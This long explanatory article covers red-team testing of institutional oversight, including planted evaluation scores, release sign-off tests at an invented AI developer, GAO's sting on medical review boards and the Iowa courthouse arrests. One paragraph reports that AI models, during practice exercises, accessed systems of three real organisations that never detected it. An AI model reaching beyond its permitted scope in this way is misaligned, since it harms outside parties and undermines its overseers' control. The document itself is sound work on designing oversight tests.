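# Red-team testing of an institution's oversight and reporting

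## What it means to test an institution's oversight

In red-team testing of oversight, authorised people try to defeat an institution's rules, reviewers and reporting lines to find out whether those defences hold. It most resembles penetration testing in computer security, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to learn whether an intruder could reach, for example, a particular server. An oversight test starts at a later stage, after someone has noticed and reported a problem. The testers check whether the report reaches a person who can act on it, and whether that person does.

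The test examines an oversight arrangement, meaning the people, rules and bodies whose job is to notice a problem, decide on it and see the decision carried out. In a bank that includes the risk department; in a hospital that runs drug trials, the ethics committee; in a company that builds AI models, the safety team, the committee that approves releases, the board and the staff hotline. The red team is the group with permission to behave as an adversary would, and the test is covert if the people under test do not know it is happening. The adversary of an oversight arrangement is more often an insider than an outsider breaking in. He may be a manager who wants a launch to go ahead, or a colleague who leaves an awkward number out of a summary. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards institute, suggests an outsider, because it describes a group that emulates attacks on "an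 enterprise's security posture".

### The six steps

For oversight to work, six things have to happen, roughly in this order. Someone notices the problem. Someone records it. Someone escalates it, which means passing it up to a person or body with the power to act. That person or body decides what to do. Other people carry out the decision. The institution informs regulators, customers or the public where they have a claim to know.

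Suppose an AI developer's rules forbid the release of any model that crosses a set limit in a safety evaluation, and an engineer sees a result over that limit. She has to recognise it as a breach rather than noise and record it where others will find it. Her note has to reach the release committee before the launch date with its meaning intact, and the committee has to rule on it. The deployment staff then have to hold the launch and stop the copy that a partner is already running. If the law obliges the company to tell a regulator, someone has to send the notice. Any of these steps can fail, even if the company's handbook covers them all.

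Noticing a problem is the step in oversight that is easiest to take for granted. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that models from the AI developer Anthropic had accessed the assets of three real organisations during what should have been practice exercises. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic tried to reach all three organisations, and the two it reached had not detected the activity, so they had nothing to record or escalate.

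An institution may also have reasons not to keep records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a developer an incentive to leave a report unacknowledged. They offer this as a possible motive and do not show that it influenced any particular company. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of the developer SpaceXAI about a serious way to bypass its model's safeguards, and received only an automated reply. He could not tell from outside whether any step had failed, or which one. The message may have gone unread, or someone may have escalated it to a manager who chose to do nothing. Only a test with inside access can distinguish between these two possibilities.

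The power to decide can also be nominal. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that the work often comes as "the last pass", when development is typically complete and any finding may mean costly rework. It also reports that this timing sets unspoken limits on what the testers can challenge. A release committee that first hears of a problem the day before launch probably faces similar limits, whatever its charter allows.

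After a decision, the work passes to people who may never have seen the original concern. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want organisations to track each issue, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem; otherwise, they write, the exercise is merely performative. Contracts can also leave the company as the only party free to inform outside bodies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, outsiders who report weapons-related flaws through the reward programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements that stop them from telling anyone else without consent, even after the flaw has been fixed.

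### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation in practice. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing US listed companies' controls over financial reporting, an auditor tests design by determining whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. The auditor tests operation by determining whether the control runs as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

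The two kinds of fault need different repairs. If the example company's hotline sends every complaint to the head of the department complained about, the design is deficient, and more diligent staff won't fix it. If the hotline goes to an independent officer who left in March, and nobody has opened the mailbox since, the design may be fine but the operation is deficient. Under the PCAOB definition, it is also an operating fault if a committee chair cannot in practice delay a launch, because she lacks the authority that the control requires. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal agencies, adds a stage called implementation between design and operation. Many controls fail at this stage because nobody sets them up after management approves and announces them.

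The PCAOB standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. By that ranking, a board gets the weakest evidence from hearing its head of compliance say the hotline is in good order, and close to the strongest from sending a concern through the hotline.

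Auditors, however, generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about attacks on AI models, which can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Similarly, if an invented concern gets lost in an inbox, the test shows that concerns can be lost there, but if it arrives, the test does not show that others will. A single failure does not mean that the whole arrangement is ineffective, since the auditing standard allows a control to deviate occasionally and still be considered effective.

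Most of what outsiders can learn about AI companies' arrangements concerns their design. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three routes for employees: an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its own safety policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies of eight companies. Their overall averages ranged from 0 to 4.9, though scores on single items went as high as 10. Five of the eight scored 9 for offering several internal channels, but two of those five scored 0 for making the policy easy to access for the people it covers. Piao, Li and Woods studied reporting from outside in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reporting flaws. An earlier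 version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The campaign group AIWI treats a bare email address or hotline as insufficient and puts publication of the full policy at level one of its scale. These assessments of documents are useful, but a company could do well on all of them even if nobody read the reports it received.

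### What other kinds of test can and cannot find

Institutions already pay for several exercises that look like red-teaming, and some of them are cheaper and better suited to particular faults.

| Exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Examine records, question staff, follow real cases through the process | Missing or badly designed controls; gaps in the paperwork | Concerns that nobody wrote down; conduct when no auditor is about |
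| Inspection | Visit and compare what they see with the rules | Breaches visible on the day | Other days; decisions taken in private |
| Penetration test | Attack a system or component within fixed limits | Technical ways in | What the institution does once someone reports the intrusion |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scripted scenario | Unclear roles; plans that contradict each other | Whether people would do under pressure what they say at the table |
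| Devil's advocate review | Argue against a plan and its assumptions | Weak reasoning before a decision | Whether a later warning gets through |
| Red-team test of oversight | Act as an adversary, or raise an invented concern, in the working institution | The point at which a real concern could stop | How often that happens; whether the rules were wise to begin with |

An audit, whether external or internal, comes closest to such a test. In what the PCAOB standard calls a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff. Auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that nobody can predict them. But an auditor can follow a transaction only because it leaves records, and a worry that an engineer mentions to her manager, who talks her out of it, leaves none. The same standard states that collusion,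 or managers overriding the rules, can defeat internal control. Auditors treat that as a known limit of the system, whereas a red team can play the part of a manager who overrides the rules and see who objects.

The line between testing an institution's oversight and penetration testing is blurred, because security specialists have widened the red team's job. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, confines penetration testing to systems and their components, within set limits of time, resources and skill. A companion entry, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2*, extends red team exercises to business processes and to deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in person. An older edition of the Center for Internet Security's CIS controls likewise has red teams cover an organisation's policies and processes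 along with its technical defences. These exercises still mostly measure how well the organisation resists and detects an attack, rather than whether the board hears of it and what the board then does.

A tabletop exercise costs the least. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an "informal, stress-free environment". The lack of stress makes the exercise good for finding holes in a plan but poor evidence of how people would act, because no participant stands to lose a launch date or a friendship by speaking up. Still, if the example company's managers cannot agree during the exercise on who may halt a release, a covert test would only find the same fault at greater expense.

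A devil's advocate challenges a proposed decision. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit named Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to argue against prevailing assumptions. Such a unit can stop a bad plan, but it can't find out whether a junior analyst's warning would reach the general staff.

### From war games to prompts

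For most of its history, "red-teaming" has included both challenging an organisation's plans and attacking its defences. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using red teams to assess classified systems, and companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. Red teams also tested physical defences, including airport security, which was the job of the Federal Aviation Administration's Red Team. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA formed a Red Cell, and the US Army founded a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers to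 challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) still defined red teaming broadly enough to include all of this, as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose measured results are used to improve defence.

Red teaming took on a narrower meaning in AI. According to CSET, many people now think of an AI red team as a group of testers who try one prompt after another to make a model produce something it should not. OpenAI has used outside testers in this way since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws "in an AI system". That definition does not cover the developer's committees and reporting lines.

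Majumdar and colleagues object that this loses the original purpose of red teaming, which they take to be critical thinking about a whole undertaking. They would have red teams question a project from its inception to its retirement, including whether the proposed oversight mechanisms are sufficient and practical. CSET, drawing on a December 2024 workshop, makes the narrower complaint that most exercises examine a single model in isolation, although many of the harms that worry policymakers arise from the systems and settings around it. Neither piece measures what the narrow approach has missed, so the case rests on argument. Majumdar and colleagues might not welcome a covert test of a company's managers, because they want a collaborative, blameless exercise and dislike the hunt for clever "gotcha" findings. That objection has some force, since staff who feel tricked may report less afterwards.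 But a collaborative exercise comes with notice, and people who know that the board is watching that week's complaints will handle them with care.

Work from 2026 comes closer to testing the institution itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shifts the target from what a model writes to what an AI agent does, and includes the human who approves the agent's actions among the controls to test. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) uses the term "governance red teaming" for testing whether oversight structures, controls and lines of accountability function under adversarial conditions, and distinguishes it from testing models and networks. He covers it in one row of a table, without a worked procedure. His own proposal is a different kind of review, in which a board has independent people grade the evidence for each assumption behind an AI strategy. He says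 the design has not been tested empirically and lists the studies it would need, including a comparison with ordinary audits and risk reviews.

Searches of the web and a preprint server on 4 December 2026 found no published account of a covert test of an AI company's board, escalation line or internal hotline. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because the searches were few and did not cover news archives, and a company that had run such a test would have reasons to keep it quiet.

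The closest published work is a one-person exercise from February 2024. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* describes sending test reports to the public contacts of AI companies that had promised the US or UK government to accept such reports. Google and NVIDIA got perfect scores. The other companies did so poorly that one could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and answering it, although every company's press contact could be found within minutes. In 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons inside Google's product and got no acknowledgement. This does not contradict Google's earlier score, because a feedback button is a different channel from a security contact. Both exercises approached the companies as outsiders. They provide evidence about whether companies respond to reports, but much less about whether those reports reach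 someone who could hold back a release.

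## Choosing what to test

An instruction to "test our oversight" is too vague to act on. Testers need a specific promise that somebody could break and a specific kind of person to try to break it. To choose these, they collect the institution's written promises, restate each one as a claim that could visibly fail, name the adversary, decide where in the process to introduce the test event, and then define in advance what will count as a pass and what as a fail. Each choice matters a great deal, as a covert test of medical research review boards in 2008 and 2009 shows. GAO, Congress's investigative arm, presented the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009).

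### From promise to claim

Promises turn up in policies, committee charters, contracts, filings with regulators and advertisements. For a public body, legal duties count as well. The example company, an invented AI developer with 2,000 staff, makes three promises in its safety policy:

- A dangerous evaluation result reaches the safety officer within 24 hours and the board's risk committee within 72.
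- No release goes ahead without the safety officer's signature.
- Anonymous reports get an answer within 30 days.

These promises are better than most because they set deadlines and name an officer, but they are still ambiguous. The 24-hour clock might start when the evaluation finishes, when an engineer opens the result, or when her team agrees that the result is dangerous. In the last case, the team could debate the result for a month without breaking the promise. "Reaches" might mean that someone sent the officer an email or that the officer read it. A summary that left out the score could also meet the deadline.

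The testers therefore rewrite each promise until two people who dislike each other would agree on whether the company had kept it. They then ask whoever owns the policy to accept the new wording. For the example company, the claims become:

1. When an evaluation score passes the limit in the safety policy, the safety officer has the score, the limit and the model's name within 24 hours of the system saving the score. Every member of the risk committee has the same facts within 72 hours of that moment.
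2. Nobody outside the company can use a new version of a model until the safety officer has signed the release record for that version.
3. Within 30 days of sending an anonymous report, the sender can read an answer, written by a person, that deals with the concern.

Under the third claim, an automated reply like the one Barton-Cooper got from SpaceXAI would be a failure.

Some promises are too vague to test. Coast IRB, a company whose review board GAO tested, advertised a "triple check" for quality on its website. Until someone specifies who checks what three times, no event could show that Coast had broken this promise. The testers should send such a promise back to its author and record it as a design fault.

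Checking the records before planning any deception can also make a test unnecessary. The example company can compare its past release dates with the signature dates in an afternoon. If three models went out unsigned, it already knows the sign-off rule has been broken and can skip the test. If every signature is in order, it still has to find out whether staff would resist pressure from a manager.

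### Naming the adversary

A control can work against one kind of person and fail against another, so the testers have to decide whom they are imitating before they design the test.

| Adversary | What he wants | What he has to work with | An event that imitates him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Nothing in particular; he is busy | His own part of the process, which he does late or badly | A dangerous result left where he would normally find it |
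| Manager under deadline | A launch on the promised date | Authority over junior staff and a plausible excuse | A request to release now and sign later |
| Executive who wants a result buried | A board that never hears of it | Influence over careers, budgets and board papers | An instruction to hold back or soften a finding |
| Outside impostor | An approval he has no right to | Forged papers and time to prepare | An application from a company that does not exist |

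The careless employee doesn't adapt, so a reminder or a better form may be enough. The manager does adapt and may try a second engineer if the first refuses, probably believing that he is doing the company a favour. An executive can also interfere with the control itself, for instance by choosing a pliable safety officer or by learning of the test and having it called off. The impostor has no power inside the institution, but he can lie about things that insiders take for granted, such as whether someone is really a doctor.

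It makes sense to start by simulating a careless employee, because if dangerous results already go missing when nobody is trying to hide them, the company learns little more by paying someone to hide them. But passing this test is no evidence that the company would catch an executive who hides results deliberately.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for outside audits of AI companies. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months, interview staff across several departments and read release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions. They can find negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice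 in the areas they examine. But they assume those areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they may miss sophisticated fraud or long-running concealment.

The third level takes years and gives auditors authority to look into any system or decision, which should let them catch most concealment, though perhaps not collusion among several parties or tampering with the monitoring itself. The fourth level includes unannounced inspections and red-teaming of the verification methods, and is the only one meant to withstand a determined and well-resourced deceiver. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. With "very high uncertainty", they estimated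 that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one about $1 million or more. The scheme is a proposal, and its claims about what each level can detect are based more on reasoning and practice in other industries than on trials at AI companies.

The gap between the second and third levels matters most for the example company. One of the paper's sample conclusions for the second level is that auditors confirmed a company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. Suppose they confirm this for the example company after an executive has had a dangerous score rewritten before it reached the safety officer. The officer signed in good faith, the signature is correctly dated, and the checklist is complete. The auditors did their work properly and would probably have caught a forgetful engineer or an impatient manager. They missed the executive because they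 checked for the officer's signature, and he had tampered with the score the officer relied on.

A covert test has the same weakness if its designers choose too mild an adversary. For example, twelve planted results could all arrive on time only because nobody tried to stop them.

### GAO's test of medical review boards

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve research on people before it starts if the research has federal funding or involves a drug or device that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The board is a panel of doctors, scientists and laypeople. Many boards belong to universities or hospitals, but some are independent businesses that charge for their reviews. A House subcommittee asked GAO to find out whether people could manipulate this system, and GAO chose to play an outside impostor. This threat was realistic, because in 2002 a man died in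 a Texas drug trial whose lead researcher had repeatedly handed control to someone with no US licence to practise medicine.

The investigators first invented a review board with made-up officials, a mailbox for an address and a website that resembled those of real boards. The subcommittee's chairman said the board's president was a three-legged dog called Trooper, according to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). The investigators registered the board online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issued a number and listed the board in its public directory. Another member of the subcommittee complained that nobody had noticed names such as April Phuls and Timothy Wittless, or a town called Chetesville, Arizona.

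Next they invented a medical device company, whose address was also a mailbox, and applied to HHS for an assurance. This is a commitment to follow the federal rules on human research, which a company must make before it can seek federal money for such research. The application named the fake board as the reviewer of the company's studies, and HHS approved it. The law required HHS to consider whether that board was adequate. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether applicants' information was true, and that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. They said closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because an applicant who lied would probably be caught when applying for funding.

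That defence overlooked another use for an assurance. The investigators put the assurance number on the fake company's website, and representatives of a real review board later said that it had made the company look credible. At the hearing, the head of the responsible HHS office compared the registration list to a telephone directory and said his office had not known that people took a listing for an endorsement. A test of the registration form alone would have found a weakness that looked harmless. GAO learned how that weakness could help an impostor because it used the result in the next stage of the test.

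The fake board also advertised for customers, promising "Fast Approval!" and describing itself as "HHS approved". Five real companies enquired. A sixth sent in a study protocol and asked the board to let one of its clinics join ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. Because the study was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency. A research coordinator later said that the low price and quick turnaround had attracted the company. The investigators turned the work down and destroyed the documents.

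Finally, the fake device company sent three real boards a protocol for Adhesiabloc, an invented gel for use after surgery on women. Under the protocol, someone other than the surgeon would pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen. The gel matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in the FDA's own guidance, and the protocol did not specify what made up 97.5% of it. The investigators also supplied a forged CV and medical licence for the lead researcher.

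Coast's board approved the study by seven votes to none and described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". The company had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale, and Coast accepted this as a reason not to assess the risks further. A quick search of the FDA's database would have found no clearance. Coast did ask for changes to make the consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. Its chair later told the committee's staff that she had voted for the study without reading the whole protocol.

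The other two boards, Fox and Argus, stopped the study because of its science. Fox asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and its manager worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis. Argus asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions, and asked when and where the procedures would happen. One of its members later told GAO that the protocol contained no evidence that the gel was safe to leave inside a body. The investigators withdrew because they lacked the medical knowledge to answer the boards' questions.

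Whether Fox and Argus passed depends on which claim is being tested. Both stopped a dangerous study, but neither they nor Coast noticed that the applicant was an impostor. No board questioned the CV or the licence, even though the licence was dated 1990 and, as one member of the subcommittee pointed out, doctors in that state must renew every two years. A fraudster with real medical training might have answered the questions that defeated GAO's investigators. Kutz records no standard set in advance for what a board should have done, and Coast took advantage of that omission.

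Coast IRB's replies changed as the facts came out. Its March 2009 news release, *Clinical Trial Fraud Detected by IRB*, credited a "routine audit" with exposing the fake study. Coast reported the unknown culprits to the FBI and other authorities. But its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the checks had followed a letter from the subcommittee on 23 February, and that a team had completed most of them in three or four hours. He called the operation an illegal fraud on an innocent company and asked why GAO had not simply called a conference. He said that defending itself had cost Coast over $100,000 and would force it to lay off at least five people. He insisted that Coast had followed the regulations, which did not require it to verify a doctor's licence.

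Dueber also argued that the approval had been right because a toxicologist had found the gel safe. The toxicologist had finished his report the day before the hearing, and he had no gel to examine because the investigators had never mixed any. This argument would have been irrelevant if GAO had announced in advance that a board fails when it approves an implant without seeing safety data. Dueber had a more serious complaint about the law and the test's effect on his staff. Anyone planning a covert test of a private company ought to settle both issues before it starts.

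On 30 March Coast IRB (2009) promised sweeping reforms, but they came too late. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists five failings, including that the board had not determined that the risks to patients were minimal or reasonable. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or admit new patients to existing ones. The FDA called its action precautionary and had no specific knowledge that any real study under Coast's review lacked adequate protection. Coast had decided to shut down by 28 April, when Koustas (2009) reported the news in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. It planned to transfer about 300 active trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

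One invented study therefore brought down a company that oversaw hundreds of real ones. It was strong evidence about Coast because the board had made an actual decision under its normal procedures. A congressman also read from Coast's records that it had approved all 356 protocols on the list over five years, with a single dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber thought the congressman might be reading from a list of audited studies rather than the full record. If the figures were roughly right, an auditor could have raised the alarm without forging anything. FDA inspectors, who usually follow two or three studies through a board's files, had visited Coast four times and found mostly minor faults until 2007, when a visit led to a warning letter about misuse of a fast-track procedure.

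The test is much weaker evidence about review boards in general. GAO picked three boards because their initial paperwork looked light, so one approval out of three can't show how often boards approve bad studies. Kutz testified that he could not tell whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg".

Kutz said the investigators dealt with HHS and the boards only by internet and fax, and he thought any telephone call, meeting or site visit would have exposed them. Dueber claimed that there had also been "verbal" contact with Coast, but gave no details. The test showed that an impostor could get an assurance from HHS and an approval from Coast without a conversation, which is itself a fault. It did not show whether an impostor would be caught if a conversation took place.

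GAO also did not test two later safeguards. It did not apply for federal funding, partly because a fake application might have displaced a real one, and it never approached the FDA. An FDA official told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a device this risky would have needed the agency's own approval before any trial. But the device company had to request that approval, so the requirement would do little to stop a company that had already forged its FDA clearance, though it would stop an honest one that had misjudged its product.

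### Three scenarios for the example company

The example company can now design a test for each of its claims by choosing an adversary, a point of entry and a pass mark.

| Claim | Test event | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous results travel upward in time | 12 invented scores over the limit, placed where staff find real ones | The officer has the full facts within 24 hours, and every committee member within 72 | The facts arrive late, incomplete or not at all |
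| No release without the signature | 8 requests by a cooperating manager to release before the officer has signed | Staff hold the release until the signature exists | Staff start the release |
| Anonymous reports get an answer | 10 seeded reports, meaning invented concerns sent through the real channel | A person answers the concern within 30 days | Silence, an automated reply, or an answer that ignores the concern |

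The planted scores imitate the work of a careless employee. The testers enter them at the first step, in the system that stores evaluation results, because the time period in the claim starts there. Handing them straight to the safety officer would skip the engineers who have to notice and record them. But if a score sits unread in the system, the testers can't learn from it whether the officer would have told the committee. They should therefore note where each score stopped and, if most stop early, run a later test that gives scores directly to the officer. Each of the company's four evaluation teams gets three scores, one midweek, one late on a Friday and one in the last week before a launch, for a total of 12.

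The eight requests resemble those a manager might make under deadline. They have to come from a real manager who knows about the test, since a stranger's request would test whether staff can spot an impostor. Four groups of deployment staff can start a release, and the manager approaches each group twice, once saying that a partner is waiting and once saying that the officer has agreed by telephone. The second excuse is harder to resist because it lets an engineer believe she is following the rule. The "release" is a harmless dummy, and the rules of engagement will limit what the manager may say.

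The ten seeded reports cover five concerns, each sent once through the web form and once through the telephone line, in different words and weeks apart. Both routes give the sender a case number, so the sender can collect an answer without giving a name. Some of the concerns should be about senior people, because a case handler may be slower to answer a complaint about the head of research than one about the canteen.

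Tests this small can reveal common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. If one dangerous result in five is lost, and losses are independent, the chance of losing at least one of 12 planted scores is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. On the same assumption, the chance is 83% for eight requests and 89% for ten reports. If only one result in fifty is lost, 12 scores will reveal the fault about 22% of the time. Real losses are probably less independent than this, since one inattentive team would lose all three of its scores, which is a reason to spread the scores across teams.

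The company also has to decide how to judge unclear cases before testing starts. The testers judge each planted score twice, at 24 and 72 hours, and a score that never reaches the officer can still pass the second time if the committee hears of it some other way. If the officer is on leave, telling her deputy counts only if the policy names one. An engineer who refuses the manager and phones the officer to check passes, but the request as a whole fails if a colleague then starts the release. If someone recognises an event as a test before acting on it, the testers void and replace that event.

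None of the three scenarios imitates an executive determined to bury a result, or an outsider with forged papers. The company can reasonably leave both for a later test, as long as it tells its board. Otherwise the directors may take 12 scores that arrived on time as proof that nobody could have blocked them.

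## Who authorises the test and whom the team answers to

Before the example company plants its first invented score, the testers need permission from the commissioning body, which is the board, regulator or other authority that orders the test and owns its results. The commissioning body can only permit what it controls. In Iowa, two testers went to jail because nobody had settled who could let them into a building. A penetration tester mostly needs to know who owns a server, but an oversight test also involves staff, contractors and sometimes other institutions. Some of the people under test may also have the power to dismiss the testers.

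### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security company Coalfire to test how well it protected court records. The branch's IT staff made the contract, which covered buildings as well as computers. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*, a local news report, says that no lawyer for the courts reviewed the agreement. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of Coalfire broke into the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm.

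The testers were carrying an authorisation letter, the signed document that proves testers act with permission. The letter described the job and gave the names and mobile numbers of state employees who could confirm it, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). The deputies contacted some of these officials and seemed satisfied. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. The testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers had already told the men they were free to go, and that Leonard took less than a minute to decide they were going to jail. He filed a complaint of possession of burglary tools and burglary, a felony that carries up to five years in prison.

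County officials said the letter was invalid because the county, not the state, owned the courthouse. The judicial branch hired two former federal prosecutors to investigate, and Associated Press (2019) reported their findings that October. The state courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, such as courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but the investigators could not say whether that authority extended to the rest of the building. The letter may therefore have been valid in a judge's chambers but not in the corridor outside.

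The two sides also disagreed about what the courts had ordered. Court administrators said they had wanted a test of electronic access to records, not "forced entry into a building", but Associated Press (2019) noted in September that the contract seemed to outline plans for break-ins. DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) maintain in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that their client had authorised physical testing at five locations. The investigators found that the contract was ambiguous about entry after business hours and that the programme was poorly supervised, but they found no deception by either party. They thought the greatest problem was that nobody had considered the effect on the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses.

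The county attorney dismissed the remaining charges, by then for trespass, in January 2020, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). On 21 January 2026, the men settled their lawsuit against the county and Leonard for $600,000. They say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it ended the lawsuit without a judgment on who had power over the building. Diaz complains that the judicial branch distanced itself from the men after the arrest, and that immunity granted by the legislature protected it from being sued. He is not a neutral source, but any tester should ask what the client will do if the police do not accept the letter.

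Iowa's chief justice, Mark Cady, apologised and required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and building security. Those changes dealt with the fault, but Cady also banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours, so the courts could no longer test their buildings' security at night. They had reason to test it, because the same two men had already got into another county's courthouse and the judicial branch's headquarters undetected.

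The courts might have needed only to ask one senior county official to join the control team, the few insiders who know about a test, manage its risks and can stop it. That official could have consented on the county's behalf and answered the telephone that night, without the deputies on duty knowing about the test in advance.

### What the mandate has to cover

For each test event, the example company should list everything the event touches and who controls it. The 12 planted scores are simple, because they sit in the company's own evaluation system. The dummy release might land on a cloud provider's servers. If a contractor runs the hotline, its employees handle the ten seeded reports, so the contractor has to agree too.

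An institution's consent does not make every part of a test lawful. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets rules for covert tests of banks in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). These tests may involve gathering data about employees and deceiving them by email, by telephone or in person. The bank's consent addresses many of the legal concerns, but the ECB still expects a thorough legal analysis for each jurisdiction. GAO tested review boards without their consent, but it had the backing of Congress, which a private red team would lack.

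The mandate also has to give the testers access to records. If a score never reaches the safety officer, the testers need the system's logs, the relevant mailboxes and the committee's papers to find out where it stopped. The mandate should grant this access in writing before the test, because a manager whose department has just failed has a motive to withhold the records.

He may also find a pretext to cut the team's budget. The commissioning body should therefore set aside money for the whole test, including a retest after any repairs, and only it should be able to dismiss the test's leader or change her pay. The manager who makes the eight improper release requests needs similar protection, because some of the colleagues he asks to break a safety rule will think less of him, and someone embarrassed by the result may write his next appraisal.

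The team needs the right to continue when a manager objects. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) requires the control team's leader to have a mandate "to take full control of the testing process" and direct access to senior management. An objection may be sound, for example if a planted score is about to delay a real repair, so the control team must be able to stop the test at once. But the control team should decide whether to stop, and the manager should have to give reasons in writing. The commissioning body can then see who tried to stop the test and judge whether safety was the real reason.

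### What goes in the authorisation letter

The mandate may run to many pages, while the letter has to persuade a suspicious stranger in a few minutes. It should contain:

- the names of the people who may act as testers, including any employee who cooperates with them
- the name and position of each signatory, and the sites, systems or groups of staff over which that person has authority
- what the testers may do, where, and between which dates and hours, with a reference to the fuller rules of engagement
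- at least two people who can confirm the letter at any hour and have the power to halt the test
- what the reader should do next: whom to call, whom not to tell, and an assurance that nobody will suffer for having stopped a tester
- who pays for legal defence and any damages if someone takes action against the testers

The Iowa letter covered the job description and telephone numbers well, but nobody with authority over the whole building had consented to the test.

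A letter is also as easy to forge as the medical licence in GAO's test, and an intruder could print an accomplice's telephone number on it. Anyone who receives such a letter should call the signatory at the number listed in the institution's own directory.

In an oversight test, the stranger is more likely to come from human resources than from the sheriff's office. Suppose an engineer at the example company reports the manager for trying to release a model without a signature. She has done what the company wants, and human resources may open a disciplinary case against the manager. If he shows his authorisation letter at once, the test ends before anyone learns whether her report would have gone further. The company's lawyer can instead hold a copy and produce it once the report has gone as far as the test requires, or earlier if the manager is about to be suspended.

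### Where the team belongs

A red team can work from several places, and each makes some faults easier to find than others.

| Home of the team | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Security department | Detailed knowledge of systems and staff; a quick start | Distance from controls it may have built; its head answers to an executive who could be a subject |
| Internal audit | A wide right to see records; usually a direct line to a board committee | Practice at acting as an adversary; freedom from executives who influence its staffing |
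| Outside firm | A fresh view; no careers at stake inside the institution | Knowledge of how things really work; some candour, if it hopes for more business |
| Regulator | Legal power; no need to please the institution | Familiarity with its routines; openness from staff who fear a penalty |

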